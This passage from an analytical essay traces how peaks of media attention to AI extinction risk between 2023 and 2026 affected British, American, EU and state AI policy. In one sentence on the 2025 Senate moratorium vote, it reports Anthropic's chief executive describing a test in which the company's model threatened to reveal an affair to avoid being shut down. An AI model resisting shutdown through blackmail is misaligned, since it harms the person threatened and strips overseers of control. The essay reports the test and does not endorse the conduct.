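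The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) also made policy requests that got less notice than the pause. It called for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large amounts of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Biden's order later dealt with computing power and watermarks. Specialists had discussed those ideas before the letter, so the overlap is weak evidence that the letter put them in the order.

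The extinction statement was a single sentence that called for reducing the risk of extinction to be "a global priority", and it proposed no specific policies. Its organisers mainly wanted to make the subject easier to discuss, and *Statement on AI Extinction* says they hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also quotes him asking for guardrails and institutions, without specifying any. Because the statement was so general, very different people could easily sign it, but governments had to decide how to act on it.

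### The British taskforce and summit

Britain announced £100 million for its AI taskforce five weeks before the extinction statement, although Barten and Meindertsma counted the money among the responses to it. Ministers had promised the taskforce even earlier, before the pause letter.

The promise appeared in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's foreign and defence strategy. According to the UK government's *PM announces major defence investment in launch of Integrated Review Refresh* (2023), the launch coincided with Sunak's arrival in the United States for the 13 March talks on the AUKUS defence pact. In the review, the government cited ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, and said it wanted a taskforce to build up "sovereign capability" in foundation models, the large, general-purpose systems behind these chatbots. Britain's fear of falling behind is enough to explain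 the promise. BT's chief data and AI officer had told MPs that the country was in an "AI arms race" and needed to invest in its own language models, Tech Monitor reported.

On 24 April, the UK government's reasons for funding an AI taskforce were still mostly economic. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers predicted growth and better public services, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption of AI could triple national productivity growth. They also promised work on safety, largely so that businesses and the public would trust the technology enough to use it. The pause letter had been in the news for almost four weeks and could have influenced the safety passages, but ministers did not mention it.

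By June 2023, the UK government had changed the taskforce's emphasis. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research at the centre of the taskforce's work. Hogarth, the new chair, had written the widely read *Financial Times* essay on "God-like AI" that April. He was also an experienced investor in AI companies, so ministers might have chosen him anyway. But a government that wanted only growth would have had little reason to choose someone who had just called for the AI race to slow down. Media coverage had not created the taskforce, but it probably shifted its focus towards safety.

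Part of that change came before the extinction statement. Sunak met the three company heads on 24 May, and their joint statement said they had discussed dangers "from disinformation and national security to existential threats" (Inquirer Technology, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*, 2023). Two days later, the *Guardian* reported that he was looking for ways to tighten Britain's approach. All three executives then signed the extinction statement. Sunak therefore heard much the same message from the same people in private and in public within a week, so it is hard to say how much the publicity added.

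The summit is stronger evidence of the statement's influence. Sunak announced it eight days after the statement, and the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes an unusually clear reference to it, mentioning the experts who had warned "last week" that AI could endanger humanity like pandemics or nuclear weapons.

The same announcement also cites May's G7 meeting, the talks with the companies and Britain's strength in AI. Sunak hoped to host a global regulator as well as a summit (ITV News, *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces*, 2023). A few days later, he planned to tell technology leaders that Britain should be the "geographical home" of AI regulation (Alliance News, *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation*, 2023). He had plenty of reasons to want an international event, so the statement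 probably influenced the summit's subject and date more than his ambition to host it.

By this time, officials' statements were also generating coverage of extinction risk. When Nerlich searched the newspapers on 8 June, many were reporting a warning from Sunak's adviser that AI could become powerful enough to kill many humans within two years. It would be hard to tell from a chart of that summer's articles and government actions whether the coverage prompted the actions or the reverse.

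Announcing a summit helped advocates by setting a deadline. Most of the extra attention from the statement should have faded within about two weeks, but civil servants still had to produce something for world leaders to sign in November. In August, they fixed the dates and announced that the talks would cover risks "at the frontier of development" (reproduced by Bletchley Park, 2023). On 26 October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech, but added that people should not lose sleep over the risk.

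At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and several companies agreed in principle to let governments test their new models before release. The institute was the more dependable result, because its staff and money did not depend on the companies keeping their word.

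### The American hearing, commitments and order

Officials in Washington had a wider mix of worries. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, five weeks after a question about extinction had drawn laughter at a White House briefing. McCabe's *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI* called the meeting the administration's most visible response yet to growing calls for regulation. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Fin24's *White House tells tech CEOs they have 'moral duty' on AI* (2023).

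The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention extinction. It records that the officials discussed testing AI systems and securing them against attack, both of which became part of later policy.

The Senate hearing on 16 May followed a similar course. According to Fortune (2023), the public concern behind it began with cheating in schools and spread to falsehoods, copyright and lost jobs. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress wanted to avoid repeating its mistakes on social media, and that this was "precisely the reason we are here today". This is a first-hand account of his motive, given on the day, and it is not about extinction.

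Blumenthal did raise extinction risk, but by accident. According to the U.S. Senate's record, he read out an old remark in which Altman called superhuman AI probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered at length about jobs. Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and said the senators should find out what was. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reported that Altman then said the technology could "cause significant harm to the world".

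Altman also suggested that the government consider licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, and told the senators that a "period of focused public attention" was the time to set them. Congress enacted neither idea, and its members did not agree on which problem they were trying to solve.

On 21 July, seven companies, including the four from the May meeting, promised the White House to let outsiders test their systems for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect the files that contain their models, and to develop watermarks. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights groups the same month and rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). The promises on testing would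 count as action on catastrophic risk, but they continued talks that began before the extinction statement.

The Senate's AI Insight Forums discussed extinction risk but did not lead to a law on it. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had announced a plan for AI legislation in April 2023, after the pause letter and before the extinction statement. He held nine closed forums between September and December. Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, took part in one, and one of the last dealt with alignment and "doomsday scenarios". At the first, Schumer asked his guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. In a roadmap published in May 2024, the senators who ran the forums called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defence.

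Biden's executive order went much further. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of its safety tests. Probably no one had used that much computing to train a model by then. The order also explicitly addressed loss of control, including models that might evade human oversight through deception among its concerns.

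Those reporting rules appear to be new. The administration's earlier documents on AI, the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a voluntary risk framework published in January 2023, included no such requirement for developers of the largest models. Between January and October, the White House shifted its focus from general principles towards catastrophic risk.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press what had moved the president to act on AI. Reed said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had learned how easily software could clone a voice. Biden had also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film gave him plenty more to worry about. An anecdote told to a reporter is weak evidence of how a long executive order came about, but no comparable witness has credited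 the open letters.

The evidence is stronger on who supplied the order's details. Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers at RAND, a think tank that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, had played a key part in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements. This fits the argument that prepared insiders shape policy. Specialists had a workable rule ready when attention to ChatGPT gave the president much of his reason to act on AI. Coverage of extinction risk may have made the rule easier to include, but this evidence shows only that an effect on the order is plausible.

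### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU began work on its AI Act before ChatGPT existed. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, with strict duties for tools that sort job applicants, for example. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which have many uses. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that lobbied to close the gap, and national governments added provisions on general-purpose systems during 2022. They adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch and too soon for the launch to have caused it.

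Coverage could still have strengthened the rules. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on AI legislation published an open letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act and asked for a global summit, seven weeks before Sunak announced one.

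The pause letter may not have changed what the European Parliament did about the AI Act. Members had discussed tougher rules for general-purpose models before the letter appeared, because ChatGPT had made it obvious that the draft did not adequately cover them. Parliament's committees settled their text on 11 May, before the extinction statement was published, so the statement cannot have shaped that text, although the full Parliament voted two weeks after the statement came out. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the statement's sentence aloud in her annual address. This shows that the statement had reached the head of the Commission, but not that it changed the regulation.

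By late October, negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments were moving towards stricter duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then objected because they feared the rules would hurt European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. They wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. Talks broke down on 10 November, one week before OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive.

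### The OpenAI board crisis

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The directors gave no example. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return and the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to follow them, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman. Late on Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would come back under a mostly new board.

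Reporters did not know why OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman. Many described the dismissal as a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it, and some blamed effective altruism, a charitable movement with ties to two of the directors. On 22 November, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery, called Q*, that they thought could threaten humanity. The Verge then quoted a source who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

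Even during the crisis, there were reasons to doubt that the board had dismissed Altman over safety. The day after the dismissal, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not safety or misconduct. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Neither man was on the board, and both had an interest in calming people down, but their explanation has held up fairly well.

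In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale finished a review for the new board, based on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found a breakdown of trust, and no sign that the directors had acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI did not publish the full report. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said that he had withheld information for years, had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT's release, and had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes.

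In October 2025, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had relied heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Safety was one of the subjects on which directors thought they could not trust Altman, but there is no good evidence that the board had seen a machine capable of ending humanity.

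The crisis was therefore an unusual peak, because no one involved had set out to warn the public and it came with no policy proposal. It was a huge news story, and for a few days concern about extinction risk was one of the leading explanations for it. But a legislator who wanted to respond could have drawn lessons about corporate governance, Microsoft's power or safety, and the directors, who stayed silent, gave little help in choosing among them.

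### Whether the crisis changed the law

The EU negotiations were the obvious place to look for an effect, because they had stalled over the same companies that were in the news. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the drama showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements with visionary leaders. But he had already wanted binding rules, so the news gave him a useful argument for his position without changing it.

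France, Germany and Italy were the governments that needed to change their position. On 18 November, the day after Altman's dismissal, Reuters reported that the three had agreed to push for "mandatory self-regulation". They could not have taken the crisis into account when they drew up that position, so any effect would have to appear in the three weeks before negotiators agreed on binding rules on 8 December. The rules would require all providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would also have to test for serious dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents.

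Within days of the deal on the EU's AI Act, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce, which suggests that the crisis at OpenAI had not won over his government. Ordinary bargaining explains the deal at least as well. Negotiators exempted many open-source models from some duties, which suited Mistral, and everyone wanted a deal before the European elections of 2024. The stricter duties for the largest models had also been under discussion before Sam Altman's dismissal. The crisis may have made it more embarrassing to argue for self-regulation, but I think it had little effect on the text.

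The Act's rules address catastrophic risk. Its preamble mentions loss of control and models that fail to follow human intentions, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Europe therefore has the firmest law to come out of 2023, and it had also been working on it the longest before the peaks. Extinction coverage probably strengthened that law a little through the members who took up the pause letter, but it did not put general-purpose models on the agenda.

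Elsewhere, the clearest official response to the board crisis was about competition, although headlines that week had mentioned the end of humanity. On 8 December, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, and cited the recent changes in OpenAI's governance. In March 2025, it decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under merger rules, and the inquiry ended without action.

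### What was left by 2026

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Under it, the Commerce Department collected some information from companies and, in September 2024, proposed a rule requiring regular reports. The rule was unfinished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The commitments companies made in July 2023 remained voluntary.

The administration had announced an American institute for AI safety during the Bletchley summit. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

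Britain had already renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute went on studying the most capable models, so people worried about extinction lost less than the new name suggests. Ministers had first promised the body in March 2023 to help Britain compete, and it became one of the more lasting results of that year's alarm. But Sunak's government never passed a law requiring companies to cooperate with it.

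The summits changed more. Sunak had used the alarm of 2023 to start the series at Bletchley, but each new host could decide what its meeting was for. The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept to Bletchley's purpose, and 16 companies promised there to publish plans for handling severe risks. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Britain and the United States both declined to sign its declaration. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 gave much of its attention to development and access.

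The European rules were harder to redirect. Their duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, well after the attention of 2023 had faded. A month earlier, the Commission had published a code of practice that lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act is binding even on companies that don't sign. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine them from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

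## Laws made between peaks and the 2025 bestseller

American legislators also worked on rules for catastrophic risk when extinction was not much in the news. According to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, people began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties after the warnings of 2023, and "just stopped talking about the end of the world". This is an impression, not a count of articles, but if it is roughly right, the lull can help show whether governments need a peak in coverage before they act. During the lull, two states passed laws on advanced AI, a governor vetoed a stronger bill, and the US Senate refused to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

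### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report serious incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill did not mention extinction, but the shutdown requirement makes most sense if a system might escape human control.

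Some of the people who had raised the alarm in 2023 directly backed the bill. One of its three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Google, many venture capital investors and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it, mostly because they thought it would hurt innovation and developers of open models.

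The lull in coverage was least noticeable in California. National newspapers followed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047, closely in August 2024, when Elon Musk endorsed it, and Hollywood actors and employees of AI companies later signed letters supporting it. Much of the coverage was about whether the bill would damage the state's technology industry. When reporters did mention extinction, it was often because of the bill.

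Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. That month he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and training data. The main purpose of SB 1047 was to reduce catastrophic risk, so concern about that risk must have helped it pass the legislature.

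### The Senate's 99–1 vote

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill by a single vote. One provision would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Technology companies and investors had argued that fifty sets of rules would slow them down. Ted Cruz, who called extinction risk "scary as hell" the following year, was the provision's main champion in the Senate. His version pressured states by tying the ban to federal broadband money.

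Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, as did children's groups, musicians and AI safety organisations. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed a five-year version with Cruz and abandoned it a day later. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children online and for privacy. Tennessee already had a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Early on 1 July, senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

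The count exaggerates how many senators cared about the issue. The compromise had already collapsed, so senators had little reason to vote for the ban, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The vote is also weak evidence of concern about extinction. Some opponents did come close to the safety argument. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the *New York Times* that the ban was too blunt, and described a test in which his company's model had threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. But Blackburn's change of mind was decisive, and her stated reasons concerned children, artists and the power of large technology companies.

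The vote imposed no new duties, but it kept state laws on catastrophic risk possible while California and New York were considering them. People worried about extinction therefore benefited from a coalition that had formed mostly around other concerns.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that incident reports be collected. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, in the legislature, and in July he expanded it along these lines.

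SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incidents it covers include a model's escape from its developer's control, so its content meets the test of addressing catastrophic risk. But it does not require an off-switch or outside audits, and it does not make developers liable for catastrophes.

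Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, and the bill met much milder opposition and received much less publicity than SB 1047 had. The legislature passed it on 13 September, three days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale, so the book's publication cannot explain the bill's passage. Newsom signed it on 29 September, 13 days after the book's publication and exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047. The book could in principle have influenced his decision to sign, but the bill followed advice he had requested himself, which is enough to explain the decision.

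New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was further along when the book appeared. Its sponsors were Alex Bores, a state assembly member with a degree in computer science, and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Gounardes told TechCrunch that he had designed the bill not to chill start-ups and academic research, a common complaint about SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations.

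Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The amended version cut the maximum fine to $3 million but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. Much of the coverage that month was about the technology industry's lobbying and President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. If the book had made Hochul more afraid of AI, she would probably have strengthened the bill, or at least left it alone.

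### An attempt to create a peak

Yudkowsky and Soares planned the book partly to attract attention. MIRI (2025) called it the organisation's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Yudkowsky accepted that the tone might put some people off but defended it with MIRI's usual argument for bluntness.

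The campaign began months before publication. MIRI offered people who preordered two online events, including a conversation between Soares and the writer Tim Urban, and ran a competition to design advertisements. Preorders matter because bestseller lists generally count them as first-week sales. *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an appeal to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that making the lists would help the book reach policymakers, and that American orders counted most. It also warned that the lists could penalise bulk orders of more than about 50 copies. MIRI told supporters not to buy copies just to inflate the numbers.

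The campaign also gathered endorsements, some of them qualified. In MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, says he is sceptical that AI development is heading towards extinction, but he recommends the authors' proposals for "serious consideration". MIRI also reports that many members of Congress, executive branch officials and their staff declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. That praise may have been politeness towards an author who had just given them a free copy. If it was sincere, these officials were the people most likely to speak up once colleagues had made the subject respectable.

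### Sales and time on the lists

The book was a modest bestseller. It entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list of 5 October 2025 in eighth place, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). It was also seventh on the newspaper's combined print and electronic nonfiction list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) shows that it had left the 15-title hardcover list a week later.

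The trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* uses figures from Circana BookScan, which tracks print sales in American shops and online. Its list for the week that ended on 20 September, which WTOP reprinted, ranked the book 13th. That is consistent with the book's eighth place in the *Times*, because the *Times* ranks advice books and cookbooks separately. Without the five such titles above it, the book would have been eighth on the *Publishers Weekly* list too.

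No reliable total for the book's sales seems to be public, but its early hardcover sales can be bounded using Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) for the week that ended on 27 September, which gives each title's sales for the week and for the year so far. Those figures show that David McCullough's *History Matters*, ranked ninth the week before, had sold at most 9,217 copies by 20 September. Yudkowsky and Soares's book ranked 13th that week, so it must have sold fewer. The next week it was outside the top 25, and the title in 25th place sold 3,694 copies. Together, these limits mean the book sold fewer than about 12,900 hardcover copies in its first 12 days, excluding foreign sales. E-books and audiobooks are also not counted.

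For comparison, Kamala Harris's memoir sold 170,124 copies in its first week. The book's first-week sales are also a poor guide to public interest, because they include months of early orders from people who already followed MIRI. The drop in the second week may therefore reflect the campaign more than how quickly new readers lost interest.

Far more people heard about the book than bought it. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI says that millions had viewed interviews with the authors. It also mentions many conversations with policymakers, an online supplement to the book and a draft international agreement. MIRI had hoped to use a book in roughly this way, but it does not say in the appeal what any policymaker did after a conversation.

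### How reviewers received it

According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, the *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* named the book among the best of 2025. Some reviewers ridiculed the authors, but several raised objections that a legislator might want answered.

The *Guardian*'s reviewer was sympathetic but not fully convinced. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that predictions of catastrophe have often failed, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. He adds that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and warns that everyone has a motive to disbelieve the book.

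A more damaging review came from a magazine whose readers already take AI safety seriously. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier argues that the field has grown and changed while the authors' conclusions have stayed the same. Yudkowsky formed his views when he expected programmers to write advanced AI by hand. Today's systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, and Collier thinks they may pick up human values from it. A MIRI employee replied, in comments on the fundraising appeal, that the method of building a powerful system was never central to the case, and that learning from data makes matters worse because even the builders do not understand the result. The employee added that the book's online supplement had already answered Collier's point.

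This dispute matters for policy because it concerns what could count as evidence. If the conclusion holds for every method of building AI, laboratory results could do very little to make the book's authors less worried. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes that complaint in its title, although it also says the book comes closer than anything else to a standard case for AI doom. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. The complaint is still reasonable, and a government that halted AI development on the book's advice would need to know what evidence would justify starting again.

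The Astral Codex Ten review compares the book's demand for a halt with a more moderate plan to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help responsible ones stay in the race, study how AI systems form goals, and decide on stronger steps when the danger is clearer and more of the public agrees. In the review's comparison, MIRI thinks this is like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. SB 53, a law about publishing safety plans, is close to the moderate plan, so it would have been an odd result of the book even if the book had come out a year earlier.

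### What politicians did with the book

The clearest political use of the book came in January 2026, when Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held it up at a congressional hearing. He recommended it and complained that AI companies were not really focused on the danger in its title. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list the hearing among the book's successes, along with praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Online, supporters saw the hearing as proof that a physical book with a blunt title gives a politician something to point to.

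Sherman was already persuaded. In June 2026 he told graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles, that he had warned an audience there about superhuman computers 21 years earlier. In the same speech, published in full in the Office of Congressman Brad Sherman's *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), he said he held hearings in 2008 on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could be a model for controlling such technologies. Some people in AI safety admitted after the January hearing that they had never noticed him, because for years almost nobody in their field had tried to build contacts in Congress.

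In the speech, Sherman described a bill he had recently introduced to fund research into a "small box" that monitors an AI system and stops it from developing ambition or a survival instinct. The bill came after the book, but it probably grew out of a worry he has had since at least 2005. It also funds research, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop development. The book gave Sherman a recent, famous title to cite and perhaps made colleagues more willing to listen. Holding up the book counts as a mention on the scale of policy effects.

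MIRI has not documented a larger effect from the book. In the comments on the fundraising appeal, a potential donor asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee, giving a personal opinion, answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk" and explained that MIRI prefers donors who do not expect it to trace every result. That may be a sensible way to fund unusual projects, but it leaves outsiders with few ways to check their influence.

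### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first several hundred signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Tens of thousands more people signed within weeks.

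The Statement's demands went much further than the sentence that company heads had signed in 2023. It set conditions for lifting the ban but did not specify who should enforce it or how to measure public support. The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom wanted no superhuman AI until it had been proven safe, or none at all. The poll measured concern about the technology but not how important respondents considered it relative to other issues.

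It is unclear whether the book led to the Statement. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, had called the book the most important of the decade, and the interviews in September may have made some signatories easier to recruit. But the institute already had experience recruiting famous signatories from the pause letter two years earlier, and approaching hundreds of people takes time, so the work may well have begun before the book was published. The dates of the first draft and the earliest invitations would show whether it did. No law seems to have followed directly from the Statement. Neither SB 53, which Newsom had already signed, nor the weakened RAISE Act contains the kind of ban the signatories demanded.

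### Did the laws depend on earlier peaks?

Legislatures can probably address catastrophic risk without a peak in media coverage, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act both passed between peaks. States often pass technology laws that few voters hear about. In May 2024, for example, Colorado adopted a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, which was unrelated to extinction risk. Publicity may have hurt California's SB 1047, which drew far more of it than SB 53 and failed. But SB 1047 would also have required much more of companies, so comparing the two bills cannot show whether less publicity helped SB 53.

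The drafting history suggests instead that the laws of 2025 were a late result of the alarm of 2023, because drafts and staff remained after the alarm faded. Wiener says that people who worked in AI in San Francisco began talking to him about the safety of large models in early 2023. He published an outline of a bill that September, less than four months after the extinction statement. The outline became SB 1047. Its veto led to the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, and SB 53 then became the model for New York's amendments. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan also resembles the companies' promise at the Seoul summit.

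The drafts clearly descend from work that began in 2023, but that does not show that the work depended on media coverage of extinction risk. The reported start date, "early 2023", could mean February, before the pause letter, when ChatGPT had already made many people in San Francisco nervous. The Center for AI Safety existed before it published its statement and might have found a legislator without it. California, home to most of the leading AI companies, also had its own reasons to take an interest.

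The second reading is still more plausible for these laws because it explains why both deal with rare disasters at a handful of companies rather than with everyday harms. It does not imply that each new law needs a new peak in media attention. If it is right, funding continued work on a draft bill after coverage declines can help produce a law two years later.

Laws passed with little public attention may also be weaker. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually get their way on issues that voters ignore, because lobbying and expertise count for more. The loss of SB 1047's strictest duties and the cut in New York's fines fit that argument. So does the defeat of the moratorium, which companies lost after it became a public fight, though mainly one about children and states' rights. Legislators may therefore be able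 to require disclosure without public alarm, but may need a good deal of it to impose burdens that large companies strongly resist.

Several kinds of evidence would help decide between the two readings. Wiener's calendar and emails from the first half of 2023 could show who approached him, whether they did so before or after 22 March, and whether they mentioned the letter. The Center for AI Safety's accounts could show whether donors paid for its lobbying arm because of the extinction statement. Bores and Gounardes could say when they first considered a bill and which documents they used, and their answers could be checked against their early drafts. It would also help to search other state legislatures for pre-2023 bills on catastrophic AI risk. If there were several, written by people who had no contact with the 2023 campaigns, the case that such laws depend on earlier peaks would be much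 weaker.

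## The September 2026 peak, Congress and the midterm elections

California and New York passed their laws with little publicity. AI extinction risk received a great deal of publicity in September 2026, but the US Congress had almost no time to act on it. When Jacob Coxon wrote his post on Tuesday 8 September, the House of Representatives had one working week left before a recess that would last until after the midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November.

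### Why Coxon's post spread

Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician with little online presence. At OpenAI and then Anthropic he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* quotes a former colleague who remembered him as a "normal researcher". This background may have made him more convincing than Jan Leike or Mrinank Sharma, who had both worked on safety, so sceptics would expect them to sound worried. But few people who saw the post probably knew what pretraining was, and it was easier to understand that he had worked at both leading companies and accused both.

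Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported on 9 September that the researcher's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. If that figure means views, more than half of the 170 million views counted the following week came in that first night. The heads of AI companies voiced support days later, so their support cannot explain the initial spread. The cause must have already been in place on 8 September or arisen within hours.

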